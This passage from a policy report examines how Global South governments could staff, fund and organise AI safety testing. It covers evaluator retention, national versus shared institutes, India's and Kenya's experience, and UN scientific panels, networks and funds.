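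The share of graduates living abroad also differs from the share who leave each year. If 5 percent of the graduates still in the country emigrated every year and nobody returned, about 42 percent of a class would be abroad after 11 years. The result would be the same if 42 percent left straight after graduation and nobody left later. The government might need better pay for experienced staff if graduates leave gradually, or more jobs for new graduates if they leave straight away. A ministry could find out which pattern is closer to the truth by tracing the last ten years of graduates from two or three local departments.

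Some emigrants may also start to return. Okolo and Raji cite research that named Bangalore, Johannesburg, São Paulo, Lagos and other cities as emerging AI centres. More local jobs give emigrants a reason to come back, though local companies may then outbid the government for them too.

### Sixty trainees for three recruits

Suppose a government needs a team of 12 people across its ministries and loses a quarter of them each year. It must then find three recruits a year. If one trainee in ten reaches the required standard, and half of those join the team and stay, each trainee has a 5 percent chance of becoming a recruit:

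trainees needed = (12 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50) = 60 a year

These rates are illustrative, but they make it possible to compare ways of improving the system.

| Change | Recruits needed each year | Trainees needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 60 |
| Three-quarters of qualified trainees stay, instead of half | 3 | 40 |
| One trainee in five qualifies, instead of one in ten | 3 | 30 |
| The team loses an eighth of its staff, instead of a quarter | 1.5 | 30 |
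| All three improvements | 1.5 | 10 |

At $12,000 each, 60 trainees would cost $720,000 a year, or $240,000 per recruit. A selective fellowship should bring more than one in ten fellows up to the standard. If half reached it and half of those stayed, 12 places would be enough to produce three recruits, and the stipends would cost $144,000.

The calculation also shows how much it is worth paying to keep someone. Under the original assumptions, preventing one departure a year saves 20 training places, or $240,000. The government could therefore raise all 12 people's salaries by up to $20,000 each and still break even if the raises prevented one departure a year. If training cost only $1,000 a place, the break-even raise would be about $1,700.

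Some years will be worse than the average, however. Even if people leave independently of one another, five or more of the 12 will leave in about one year in six. And 60 trainees will produce fewer than three recruits in about two years in five. To be 90 percent sure of getting three, the government would need about 105 trainees. It would be cheaper to keep in touch with qualified people from earlier years who took jobs in banks or universities, and invite them to apply when a post opens.

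The team also loses experience. At these rates, only about five of the original 12 will remain after three years, so most of the people who negotiated a three-year AI contract will have left by the time it ends. Their successors will need the original test cases, grading rules and correspondence with the vendor.

A ministry might need to train fewer people if it selected them better. IndabaX, the Indaba's network of national events, held 44 events in 2025 with an average grant of about $2,000. For a similar sum, a ministry could help fund a weekend in which students test a small open-weight model in a local language. The students would get some practice, and the ministry would see how they work before offering anyone a year's training.

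### Ways to keep people, or borrow them

A six-month secondment to a foreign AI safety institute gives a new evaluator an experienced supervisor. It takes up 6 of the team's 144 person-months a year, and the host might hire the visitor. To reduce that risk, the two governments can agree in writing to a two-year ban on hiring her, and her ministry can promise her a specific project and a higher grade when she returns. The host doesn't have to be a rich country. *Training for Public Servants* (2025), an entry in the OECD's list of AI policies, describes a government that is sending civil servants to India for a six-month AI course. A foreign evaluator could also come to the ministry and train several people at once, which would require only one visa.

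Joint university posts suit a country that already has one or two good evaluators. An evaluator might spend three days a week at the ministry and two at a university, where she can publish, use the university's computers and train students. Her teaching helps make up for the shortage of teachers. But her two employers need to agree on her workload and on which test results she may publish. A joint post also won't fix low pay if both employers use the same public pay scale.

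A return fellowship pays someone who has trained abroad to come home for a fixed period. It is probably the fastest way to get an experienced evaluator. At an assumed $60,000 a year, a two-year fellowship would cost $120,000. If half the fellows stayed afterwards, each lasting recruit would cost $240,000, the same as in the training example, but the government would also get two years of work from those who left. The main difficulty may be that local colleagues resent earning much less for similar work. A government can reduce this by opening the higher pay grade to anyone who passes the same practical test.

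People who don't want to return can help from abroad. An emigrant in Toronto could design a test, check code or grade answers in Hausa, if the ministry's rules allow it to pay someone overseas. She couldn't visit clinics, and she should not see patients' records without a clear legal basis and secure access. Remote work therefore suits tests of a model better than audits of its use.

Diaspora networks cost the least because members may volunteer. If 12 people each give five days a year, the government gains 60 days of expert help, or about three person-months. They could give a second opinion on a vendor's report or explain a new model to ministers. They can't provide a daily service or be relied on in an emergency, because their own jobs will come first. Some may work for the developers whose models the government is assessing, so members should declare their employers and stay out of tests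 that affect those employers.

A government without an experienced evaluator should probably begin with a secondment or a return fellowship, because students at home would have nobody to correct their work. Once it has one, a joint post lets that person train others. If good people keep leaving despite interesting work, the government will have to pay them more, which may mean employing them outside the ordinary civil service.

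## Should a country build its own institute or share one?

An institute with its own pay scale might keep evaluators who would leave a ministry, but it would need a director, a legal basis and some reason for AI companies to deal with it. A government could instead put the same people in an existing regulator, pay universities to run the tests, or share one team with its neighbours.

The table compares these four forms for a hypothetical country. The costs are illustrative and assume $50,000 a year per analyst, including overheads. The unit inside a regulator has five analysts and $50,000 for graders, travel and rented computers. The university network has two officials and six research contracts of $50,000 each.

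| Form | Yearly cost | Independence | Model access | Speed | Secret information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | About $10 million | Depends on who appoints the director and controls publication | Best chance with foreign developers | Slow to found, quicker afterwards | Can vet staff and store classified material |
| Unit inside a regulator | $300,000 | The law may protect it from ministers, but it may be close to the companies it supervises | Good for systems those companies use, poor for unreleased models | Can start within months | Can handle business secrets, less often intelligence |
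| University network | $400,000 | Free to publish, but may need company grants | Mostly open-weight models and researcher accounts | Depends on how quickly it awards contracts | Poor |
| Regional body | $1 million for a tenth of a $10 million institute | No single minister controls it, though one may be able to block it | Could bargain for several markets at once | Slow whenever members must agree | Only what members will show one another |

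The cheaper forms also do much less. A unit of five people could run the Hausa test and read other people's reports, but it couldn't maintain a laboratory for testing AI models' hacking or biological skills.

### Who do the testers answer to?

An institute can be independent of AI companies and still depend on a ministry that wants AI to succeed. India's government is setting up its institute within the IndiaAI Mission, its programme for building a national AI industry, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The budget table in Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) shows that the mission has budgeted almost 100 times as much for Indian foundation models (large general-purpose ones) as for safety. The institute may therefore have to criticise models that the mission funded. A fixed term for the director and a legal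 right to publish without the mission's approval would make such criticism easier.

Testers housed elsewhere still face conflicts of interest, though different ones. A financial regulator may hesitate to report a fault in software it has already allowed banks to use. Academics can publish results that embarrass a company, but a department that relies on that company's free computing credits may avoid testing its models. Wherever they work, testers should declare their funding and not test models made by their funders.

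Industry can also gain influence through advisory bodies. In April 2026 India set up a committee to assess emerging AI capabilities and identify risks. Its members include representatives of Nasscom and two other industry bodies, according to Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*. Companies have information that officials need, but their representatives should not choose which models the government tests.

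### Access and secrets

A foreign developer has more reason to show an unreleased model to a government than to a professor. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* describes a report that found that government status helps institutes get access to leading models and gives them leverage over reluctant companies. Britain's institute, for instance, has partnerships with Google DeepMind and other laboratories. A small country's institute would have the same official status but a much smaller market to bargain with, so Britain's example is weak evidence that a small country would get access by founding one.

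Sangbu Kim of the World Bank suggested at a February 2026 meeting in New Delhi that countries with little capacity could also learn by joining large technology companies in red-team exercises, or staged attacks (Digital Watch, *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). This would give new evaluators useful practice, but a company would have helped design the tests.

Some of the most useful information is secret, such as an intelligence warning about a new attack or a list of unrepaired flaws in government systems. A national institute can vet its staff and keep such material in a secure room, but a university laboratory full of visiting students mostly can't. On the military side, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Global Innovation Square, an Indian policy initiative, argued in Hindustan Times on 1 October 2026 that the company selling a system should not be the only one to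 vet it if the system may one day inform decisions about the use of force.

Sharing an institute makes secrets harder to keep. Suppose each government has a 2 percent chance a year of leaking a given secret. If ten governments hold it and leaks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 18 percent a year. Members would probably respond by not sharing their most sensitive material. A regional body should therefore not be the only place where a country's cyber defenders learn about new models.

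### What does an institute cost?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard give $10 million as the average budget of the institutes in the international network, with staffs of "a few dozen people". They cite no source for the budget figure and don't say what period it covers.

Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists the funding of several institutes in 2024:

- The United States gave its institute $10 million for 2024/25.
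- Britain had secured £100 million for its institute until 2030, or about £17 million a year if it spread the money over six years.
- The European Union gave its AI Office €46.5 million to set itself up, but the office also enforces the EU's AI law, so this is not just a testing budget.

These three figures can't be meaningfully averaged, because one is a yearly budget, another covers several years and the third is start-up money. The $10 million figure matches the American budget and is about half the British one. It is a reasonable figure for planning a full but modest institute, but not an established average. Salaries are lower in most of the Global South, but governments there would still pay world-market prices for accelerators and experienced evaluators.

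Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite the Brazilian government for the $4.25 billion total of Brazil's AI plan, but they give no source for their claim that less than 0.5% of it goes to oversight. If they are right, oversight gets less than $4.3 million a year over five years. That would have to cover every kind of oversight, and it is well short of what a $10 million institute would need, even before paying for audits.

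India's budget makes such a small share believable. Its AI mission has 10,371.92 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million), or roughly $1.25 billion, for five years. The "Safe & Trusted AI" programme gets 20.46 crore of that, about 0.2 percent, which comes to about $2.5 million, or $500,000 a year. An institute with a budget of $10 million a year would cost 20 times as much, but still only 4 percent of the mission's budget.

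### India's institute after 20 months

India announced in January 2025 that its institute would have a "hub and spokes" structure, in which a central office would set the work and universities, companies and other partners would carry it out. In May 2025 IndiaAI, the agency that runs India's AI mission, invited organisations to become partners and described the institute as already established. Each partner would open a "cell", and the institute would divide the technical work among the cells by expertise.

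A hub-and-spoke institute suits India, which has 22 official languages and specialists in many cities. But a central office still has to choose the tests, keep the questions private and make sure that results from Chennai and Delhi are comparable, or the arrangement amounts to ordinary research grants.

India has been slow to build the hub. Sixteen months after the announcement, IndiaAI's official advertisement, *Director* (2026), sought a director on contract, with applications due by 2 June 2026. The new director's duties included finalising the institute's scope of work. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reported that on 7 October the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said the mission planned to add safety projects once the institute was formally constituted.

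The mission chose eight safety projects in a first round. In October 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, announced five more, including work on bias audits and resilience testing, chosen from over 400 proposals. Shrivastava also counted 13 projects, so the total seems not to have grown in a year. The second call for proposals opened in December 2024, so selection took about ten months, long enough for developers to replace the models that applicants had in mind. A university network could avoid this delay by signing standing contracts and sending out new tests as they come up.

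Chaudhuri argued for an institute in his October article, writing that India cannot yet test frontier models, or the standards that govern them, for itself. His more precise claim is that no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing the models released to Indian users, so capable university teams may still exist. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, said at the event where Shrivastava spoke that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. That is compatible with Chaudhuri's statement that work on Indian benchmarks is under way.

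Money was probably not the main obstacle. Financial Express reports that the government set aside 2,000 crore rupees for the mission in the 2025/26 financial year, then cut that to 800 crore. The difference, about $145 million, would pay for an institute with a $10 million annual budget for 14 years. Leadership may have mattered more. Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO* reports that the mission's top job was vacant until the government gave it to an official who also runs the national identity authority.

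### Kenya, Brazil and two networks

Kenya has published test results but no clearly identified institute, almost the reverse of India. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, Kenya was not among the ten countries that signed the network's founding statement with the EU in May 2024. It joined later and took part in two joint tests. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, has described Kenya as the network's only member from the Global South, while Galdon Clavell and Magaard also count Singapore. Neither names the Kenyan body behind the membership or gives its budget. A government hoping to copy Kenya would want to know who employs the graders and whether they are permanent staff or brought together for each exercise.

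*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, the Centre for Communication Governance's survey of existing and upcoming AI safety institutes (AISIs), includes Brazil. Brazil has a funded AI plan, a bill that would let regulators accredit auditors, and a national supercomputer at a public research laboratory. These would be useful foundations for an institute, but they are not evidence that one is working.

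Malaysia used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, to establish the ASEAN AI Safety Network. At a meeting in February 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the network aims to build national capacity and coordinate across the region. He warned that standards would have no impact without agencies able to enforce them. Digital Watch's summary of the meeting lists long-term funding for the network among the unresolved issues and gives 12 to 18 months, which means until 2027, for getting it working.

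The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI belongs to research and civil society organisations, not governments. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch reported that, besides its work on benchmarks, purchasing and health systems, the network planned to classify harms to women and study effects on jobs. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries were unlikely to have their own institutes soon, and that groups close to users could find risks that laboratory tests miss. The network can publish freely, but it cannot force companies to hand over records.

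| Case | Announcement | Known staff and money | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's institute | January 2025 | Director's post advertised in 2026; the wider safety programme has about $500,000 a year | None known |
| Kenya | Joined the network after May 2024 | Graders and task writers; no named institute or budget | Contributed to two joint tests |
| Brazil | Appears in a survey of existing and upcoming institutes | Reportedly under $4.3 million a year for all AI oversight | None known |
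| ASEAN AI Safety Network | 2025 | No known staff or budget | None known |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | February 2026 | Staff of member organisations; no known budget | Five projects planned for the first year |

Having too many networks is also a risk. At the same launch, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, pointed to others starting in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate rather than compete. He leads one of the network's founding members and also sits on India's new expert committee. If each new body recruits the same few specialists, a region could have several more organisations but no more people able to evaluate AI.

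### Lessons from existing institutes and older partnerships

The Centre for Communication Governance, at National Law University Delhi, compared institutes in ten countries and the EU. It warns that their experience may not fully apply to the Global South, where money is scarcer and bias and low digital literacy pose particular risks. It advises new institutes to give several groups a role in governing them, seek more representation in international safety work, and allocate their limited money and technical skill strategically. This advice is sensible but general, so a ministry still has to decide, for instance, whether patients' groups can vote on the testing programme or are only consulted.

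The centre also notes that AI policy is shifting globally from safety towards innovation. Kore and Dhawan observe in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that France and others appeared to move the summit series away from safety at its Paris meeting in February 2025. A new institute that copies a foreign partner's programme may lose that partner when priorities change abroad. According to the Centre for Communication Governance's *Operationalising AI Safety* (2025), the centre's launch was an official preliminary event for India's AI summit, so the centre was advising a government it also cooperates with.

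Older partnerships between developing countries give more concrete warnings. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes how Brazil's agricultural research agency, EMBRAPA, took farming methods from the Cerrado, Brazil's savannah, to Mozambique, Ghana, Senegal and elsewhere. The cooperation began in the 1970s and grew through the 2000s. It supported new research centres and raised yields in some regions, but the original methods also contributed to soil degradation and water stress in places. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then developed versions that used less water.

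A shared AI test could repeat EMBRAPA's problem. Brazil could give Mozambique a good Portuguese test of a medical chatbot, but it wouldn't cover patients who speak Makhuwa or clinics with different medicines. The partnership would also need to train people in Mozambique to rewrite the test cases and give them permission to do so.

India's Pan-African e-Network linked African institutions to Indian universities and hospitals for teaching and medicine. Sharma and Munga say its top-down structure caused bureaucracy, and that it suffered delays and confusion over who was responsible for what. They think it still transferred some technology and strengthened technical ties. For AI, they recommend building on existing projects, creating lasting places where officials and engineers can work together, and tying finance to shared results. They also prefer working groups with a deadline and a product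 to deliver, and suggest that technical institutions may cooperate better than diplomats.

Countries could share computing power and data, as two existing projects do. South Africa's publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing also serves researchers across southern Africa, so neighbouring countries can use a large machine without buying one. LatAm-GPT, a language model project that Chile coordinates, combines data from more than 30 institutions, which keep control of their data and license it for limited uses. The same arrangement could work for private test questions. For example, a health ministry could let a regional team test models on its Hausa questions without letting anyone publish them or train a model on them.

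### Ten countries and one institute

If ten countries split the cost of a $10 million institute equally, each pays $1 million for a share in a staff of perhaps 40, which it could hardly afford alone. But the same $1 million would pay for three of the five-person units at home, and those would work only on the country's own problems.

Testing in many languages could quickly take more time than a shared institute's staff have. The Hausa test needs about two person-months of work. If each of ten members wants a question tested in three languages, and no two members share a language, that question requires 30 tests and 60 person-months. If each member proposes two such questions, the work would take 1,200 person-months. An institute with 40 staff has 480 person-months a year, so this is two and a half times what they could do even if they did nothing else. Local graders could take on much of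 the work, but someone would have to pay them.

The members therefore have to choose, and they would probably never vote to run tests in a language that only one of them uses. A charter could prevent this by reserving half of the staff's time for the members' own projects. Each member would get 24 person-months a year, enough for a dozen tests like the Hausa one, and the other 240 person-months would go to joint priorities. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) offers good criteria for choosing joint work, which should be urgent, match the institutes' skills and benefit from being done together. Safety standards for companies easily meet these criteria, but a study of one country's welfare office does not.

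Equal payments may also be unfair to members with small economies. Suppose ten members divide half of a $10 million cost equally and the other half in proportion to the size of their economies. A country with 40 percent of the group's combined output would pay $2.5 million, and one with 1 percent would pay $550,000. Small economies would pay less than under an equal split, but if the largest member left, the other nine would have to raise their payments by a third or cut staff.

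Agreement takes time as well. If all ten governments must approve an urgent test, and each has a 90 percent chance of answering within a week, the chance that all of them answer in time is only about 35 percent. The charter should let the director start urgent work and explain it to the members afterwards.

A cheaper arrangement would share less, with each country keeping a $300,000 unit in one of its own regulators and paying $200,000 towards a $2 million regional team. The total is $500,000 per country, half the price of the shared institute. The regional team rents the machines, negotiates with developers, trains evaluators and keeps methods comparable. The national units choose local questions, write the cases and keep their own confidential material. None of them could run a first-rate hacking laboratory, so they would still rely on other countries for that evidence. The African institute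 that Segun and colleagues proposed could start in this form, and a proposed UN fund might eventually pay for part of it.

Sharma and Munga argue that cooperation can deepen dependence instead of reducing it if the participating countries contribute no money, so they would probably object to donors paying for everything. A foreign grant for the first two years is less risky if each government has already agreed to pay from the third.

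### Should basic regulators come first?

For some governments, even $500,000 a year is hard to justify. An analyst may discover that a lender's software rejects street traders, but nothing changes unless a regulator can order the lender to stop. The same $500,000 would pay for 20 inspectors at $25,000 each. Gobind's warning about standards without enforcement supports this objection, as does Orembo's point that many AI safety measures assume institutions some countries lack.

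But a regulator also needs evidence, because an inspector who can't tell whether a lender's error rates mean anything has little basis for ordering a change. Cyberattacks can also hit a country before it has finished building its regulators. Chaudhuri adds the diplomatic argument that "a voice without evidence carries little weight" when others write the standards. That argument matters more for India than for a country that sends one delegate to the meetings.

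The objection is convincing against a $10 million institute in a country whose regulators can't yet enforce ordinary consumer law. It is much weaker against two or three analysts who work inside a regulator, because they make the inspectors around them more effective. Such a country should strengthen its most capable regulator and put the analysts there. If that regulator is the central bank, the analysts will start with lending and fraud and may neglect hospitals, so their mandate should allow other ministries to ask for their help.

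Podar, Baffour and colleagues, a group of young advocates from several countries, support new institutes in the Global South but have suggested checking the obstacles first. Before the Paris summit, their report *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* called for a feasibility study to start within six months, with plans to set up institutes within two years. A government could do a practical study of its own by advertising two posts, running one test in a local language and asking several developers in writing for access. The results would show whether the main obstacle is people, method or access.

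A unit has a good case for becoming an institute once other ministries have used tests it published and it is losing work or access because of its place in government. For example, a developer might refuse to share an unreleased model with a banking regulator, or an intelligence agency might refuse to brief staff who lack clearances. If the unit's only problem is hiring, a new institute will have the same problem unless it can pay more.

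## What can international bodies supply, and on what terms?

However a government organises its analysts, they will get much of their evidence and training, and perhaps some of their funding, from abroad. The suppliers include scientific panels, networks of institutes, UN bodies, other governments and AI companies. Before a ministry accepts help, it should know who chose the subject, who pays, and whether it may publish results the supplier dislikes.

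### Two reviews of the science

Two yearly reviews summarise research on AI for governments. The older one, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Independent researchers write the report and decide its contents. About 30 governments and international organisations nominate experts who comment on drafts, and Britain's AI safety institute provides the staff. The report covers only general-purpose AI, so it is of little use to a ministry that has doubts about a statistical formula, such as the one that scores children in Latin America.

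The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers the opportunities and risks of all civilian AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, an open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people based on their expertise and a balance of disciplines, regions and gender, with no more than two from any country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They summarise existing research rather than run tests, and they must declare any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict.

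The General Assembly created the panel by consensus, but the United States and Paraguay later voted against the appointments. The vote was 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations record. The other 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The objection did not keep American experts out, since two of the 40 nominees were from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The objection could matter more if it makes American developers less willing to share unpublished results, because the panel is not a regulator and depends on what others disclose.

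The panel's independence from the UN itself is harder to judge. The UN is not allowed to review or approve its findings, but Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates the panel's staff and also promotes UN plans for AI. The panel published a brief on building AI capacity the day before a UN summit that Gill helped organise. But when its members launched their first report in July, they rejected criticism that they should have recommended policies or called for an international body to review advanced models before release, according to the news site Arab48.

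Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. If the same warning appears in both reviews, a minister should not count it as two independent confirmations, because the reviews share a leader and presumably rely on many of the same studies.

### What a review can't tell a ministry

A review can summarise only the tests that somebody has done. Leading speech recognition systems make errors less than 6 percent of the time in English but more than 60 percent of the time in Yoruba, according to a Gates Foundation report cited in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). That figure is a clear warning for a health ministry that wants nurses to dictate symptoms in Yoruba. But if the nurses speak a language that nobody has tested, even the best review can offer only a guess based on other languages.

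According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN panel's November brief recommends test sets made with native speakers because they let countries see how systems perform in their own languages and settings. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel also found that data has the highest reuse value of any investment in AI capacity, although it currently attracts the least money.

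The ministry can reuse the cases from the Hausa safety test to test other models. The original test took 308 hours, about 208 for writing and translating the cases and 100 for grading the answers. Testing a second model would require only the grading, or about a third of the time. Without the English comparison, grading would take 50 hours. Reuse saves this time only as long as the cases stay private and still resemble what nurses type.

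Reviews are also slow. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026 and will publish its next annual report in time for a meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Shorter briefs can fill some of the gap, but a ministry signing a contract in January can't wait for them.

Governments can also supply evidence to these reviews. The panel plans further consultations, so a ministry that publishes a careful Hausa test early in 2027 may see it in a later report. Analysts can also note the country and language behind each important finding in the reviews. Findings with no evidence from similar places are candidates for local tests.

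### How does a country join the institutes' network?

The international network of AI safety institutes offers practice in testing through its joint tests, which the reviews do not. It began with the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), signed by Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the European Union. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

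Germany, Italy and the United States signed the statement but did not take part in the second joint test, which covered languages. Kenya took part although it had not signed.

The Seoul text is a statement of intent with no application procedure, so Kenya's experience is the most useful guide for a poorer country. Kenya brought a team that could judge answers in Kiswahili, which the other members lacked. A government that wants to follow Kenya could name one body to represent it, offer graders for a language that no member covers, and ask to observe the next joint test before applying for membership.

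The work itself need not take much staff time. Kenya's part in the third test included 312 Kiswahili results. If two graders each spent ten minutes on every result, grading would take 104 hours, or less than one person-month. Writing tasks and attending meetings would add to that.

Existing members decide which models to test and which risks to cover, and a new member with one vote and two graders is unlikely to change those choices quickly. It would still learn the testing method, which it could apply to its own questions at home.

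### What have the UN's 27 centres delivered?

A second network with a similar purpose, the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, shares training, knowledge and computing but is not mainly a testing body. Saudi Arabia and Kenya started it, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, and the UN supports it.

Its growth looks fast, but the published counts measure different things:

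| Date in 2026 | Count |
|---|---|
| February | 14 countries had nominated institutions |
| 5 July | 19 countries and organisations signed a cooperation framework |
| 6 July | More than 20 countries had nominated centres |
| 23 November | 27 centres in five regions |

A country can nominate more than one centre. Brazil, for example, nominated two universities. The rise from 14 to 27 therefore doesn't mean that the number of countries almost doubled.

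By February the network had produced mostly organisational results. Members had agreed a cooperation framework, and representatives of six centres had met in Dakar. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that members had also started using "offer sheets", on which each centre lists the services it can provide, and were planning a guide for countries that want to set up a centre. A health ministry could use the sheets to find a centre that teaches sampling or has people who can grade Portuguese text.

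Women Elevate, a Saudi programme that teaches women about AI online, has the most impressive numbers. The head of the centre that runs it said 29,000 women had registered and 6,000, from 86 countries, had completed the course in a year, with a completion rate of 89 percent. But 6,000 is only 21 percent of 29,000, so the 89 percent presumably covers only the women who started the course or were due to finish it, about 6,700 in all.

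The course lasts 26 hours and ends with a Microsoft certificate in AI basics. Kenya has used a version of it to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry. The course may be a cheap way to introduce many officials to AI, but it is too short to produce evaluators. It is also mainly one member's achievement, and the published figures don't show what the network added.

In July the members issued a joint statement praising the network's progress. Better evidence would be a record of requests from governments, showing the date of each request, the centre that answered and what the government was able to do afterwards. A ministry could start this record by asking for one specific service, such as two weeks of training for graders, and publishing what happened.

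### What did the Bridgetown summit ask for?

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados. At the end, Guterres called on governments to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story. The framework would include:

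- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support to help every country put these into practice

The summit produced two versions of the request. One was to develop a framework within the next year, which the news agency AFP quoted Guterres as asking of governments, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The other was only to start talks within a year, which is much easier. Neither version is binding, because the closing declaration is a political appeal from the hosts. Before the summit, Gill had said that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation, Global Issues reported.

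Thirty-two states and the European Commission had already signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. Such a requirement would give countries some leverage over companies that no UN declaration provides, though a small country would probably have to act with its neighbours to use it.

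Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, the two leading AI powers, and it is unclear who will formally join the appeal. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the work will pass to the next Secretary-General. He said he would recommend that his successor pay particular attention to control of AI.

The next obvious deadline is the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first, in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, which would be about two-thirds of them. The Dialogue gives those countries a place to ask for things, but it can't make or enforce rules.

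A new framework could also add to the confusion. More than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist, and hardly anyone tests whether they work, according to *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM. A government could therefore concentrate on the parts that work only if countries agree on them, above all incident reports. Guterres wants countries to report serious incidents across borders, and a common form would let an analyst in Accra compare a breach there with one in Canberra. But the Medicare breach came to light because OpenAI sent an email, so a form would help only if companies had a duty to fill it in.

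Governments can adopt some UN proposals without an international agreement. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres proposed in Geneva that companies should not release AI systems accessible to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. An education ministry can put that requirement in its next contract.

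### What would a $3 billion fund pay for?

Guterres has also proposed a global fund for AI capacity. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 percent of the annual revenue of a single technology company, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. The Bridgetown declaration in November sought about the same amount in initial pledges but named no donors, so governments should not budget for this money yet.

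The fund's $3 billion target is about 0.6 percent of private spending on AI infrastructure in the previous year, which Guterres said had approached half a trillion dollars. But assessment costs far less than building AI. If the fund reached its target and set aside 1 percent for assessment, that $30 million would pay for 20 of the five-person units for five years, at $300,000 a year each.

But the fund might not pay for such units. In New Delhi, Guterres listed its purposes as skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". An earlier UN report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), described a minimum capacity that every country needs in four areas: computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models. Testing is not a separate area, so a country could meet the minimum in all four and still put a chatbot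 in its clinics without checking whether it sends haemorrhage patients to hospital.

The same report divides countries into five tiers of AI maturity. For the two lowest, it suggests a small amount of local computing plus cloud services, funded by taxes, philanthropy or aid. This much computing would be enough to test small open-weight models. The report found that 59 percent of UN members, and 84 percent of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024. If donors require a strategy before they provide funding, the countries with the least capacity could wait longest.

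Governments that want the fund to support assessment should therefore ask for this before its rules are settled. They could propose that every grant for a public AI system reserve 5 percent for an independent test before launch and an audit a year later. On a $2 million project, that would provide $100,000, enough to run the two-person-month Hausa test and leave a reasonable sum for following up patients.

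### What other governments and companies offer

While the UN fund looks for donors, several governments and companies already offer help, mostly with using AI rather than assessing it.

India probably has the longest record. Its technical cooperation programme, ITEC, has trained officials from 160 countries since 1964. Amit Shukla of India's foreign ministry said in the session recorded by Digital Watch that ITEC offers around 10,000 fully funded places a year in nearly 400 courses. Only some of these cover AI. A government could ask India for a course on testing, since ITEC already funds places and travel and has about 100 institutes to choose from.

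China's best-documented offer is training at a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, a founding member of the UN capacity network. In the year to July 2026, the centre ran courses on AI ethics, security governance and international cooperation for officials and researchers from the Global South, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). This official Chinese source doesn't include the number of trainees or any results. For assessment, China's open-weight models may be more useful than its courses.

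In July 2025 China also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Before joining, a government would want to know who appoints the staff, how members vote, and whether a member could publish a poor result for a Chinese model. The answers matter more than the body's location, and a government should ask the same questions of a body based in Washington or Geneva.

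The United States has concentrated on exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote complete packages of American AI, from chips and models to applications. A buyer could get excellent technology, but the programme exists to sell it. Access can end suddenly, as it did for Mythos and Fable in June 2026.

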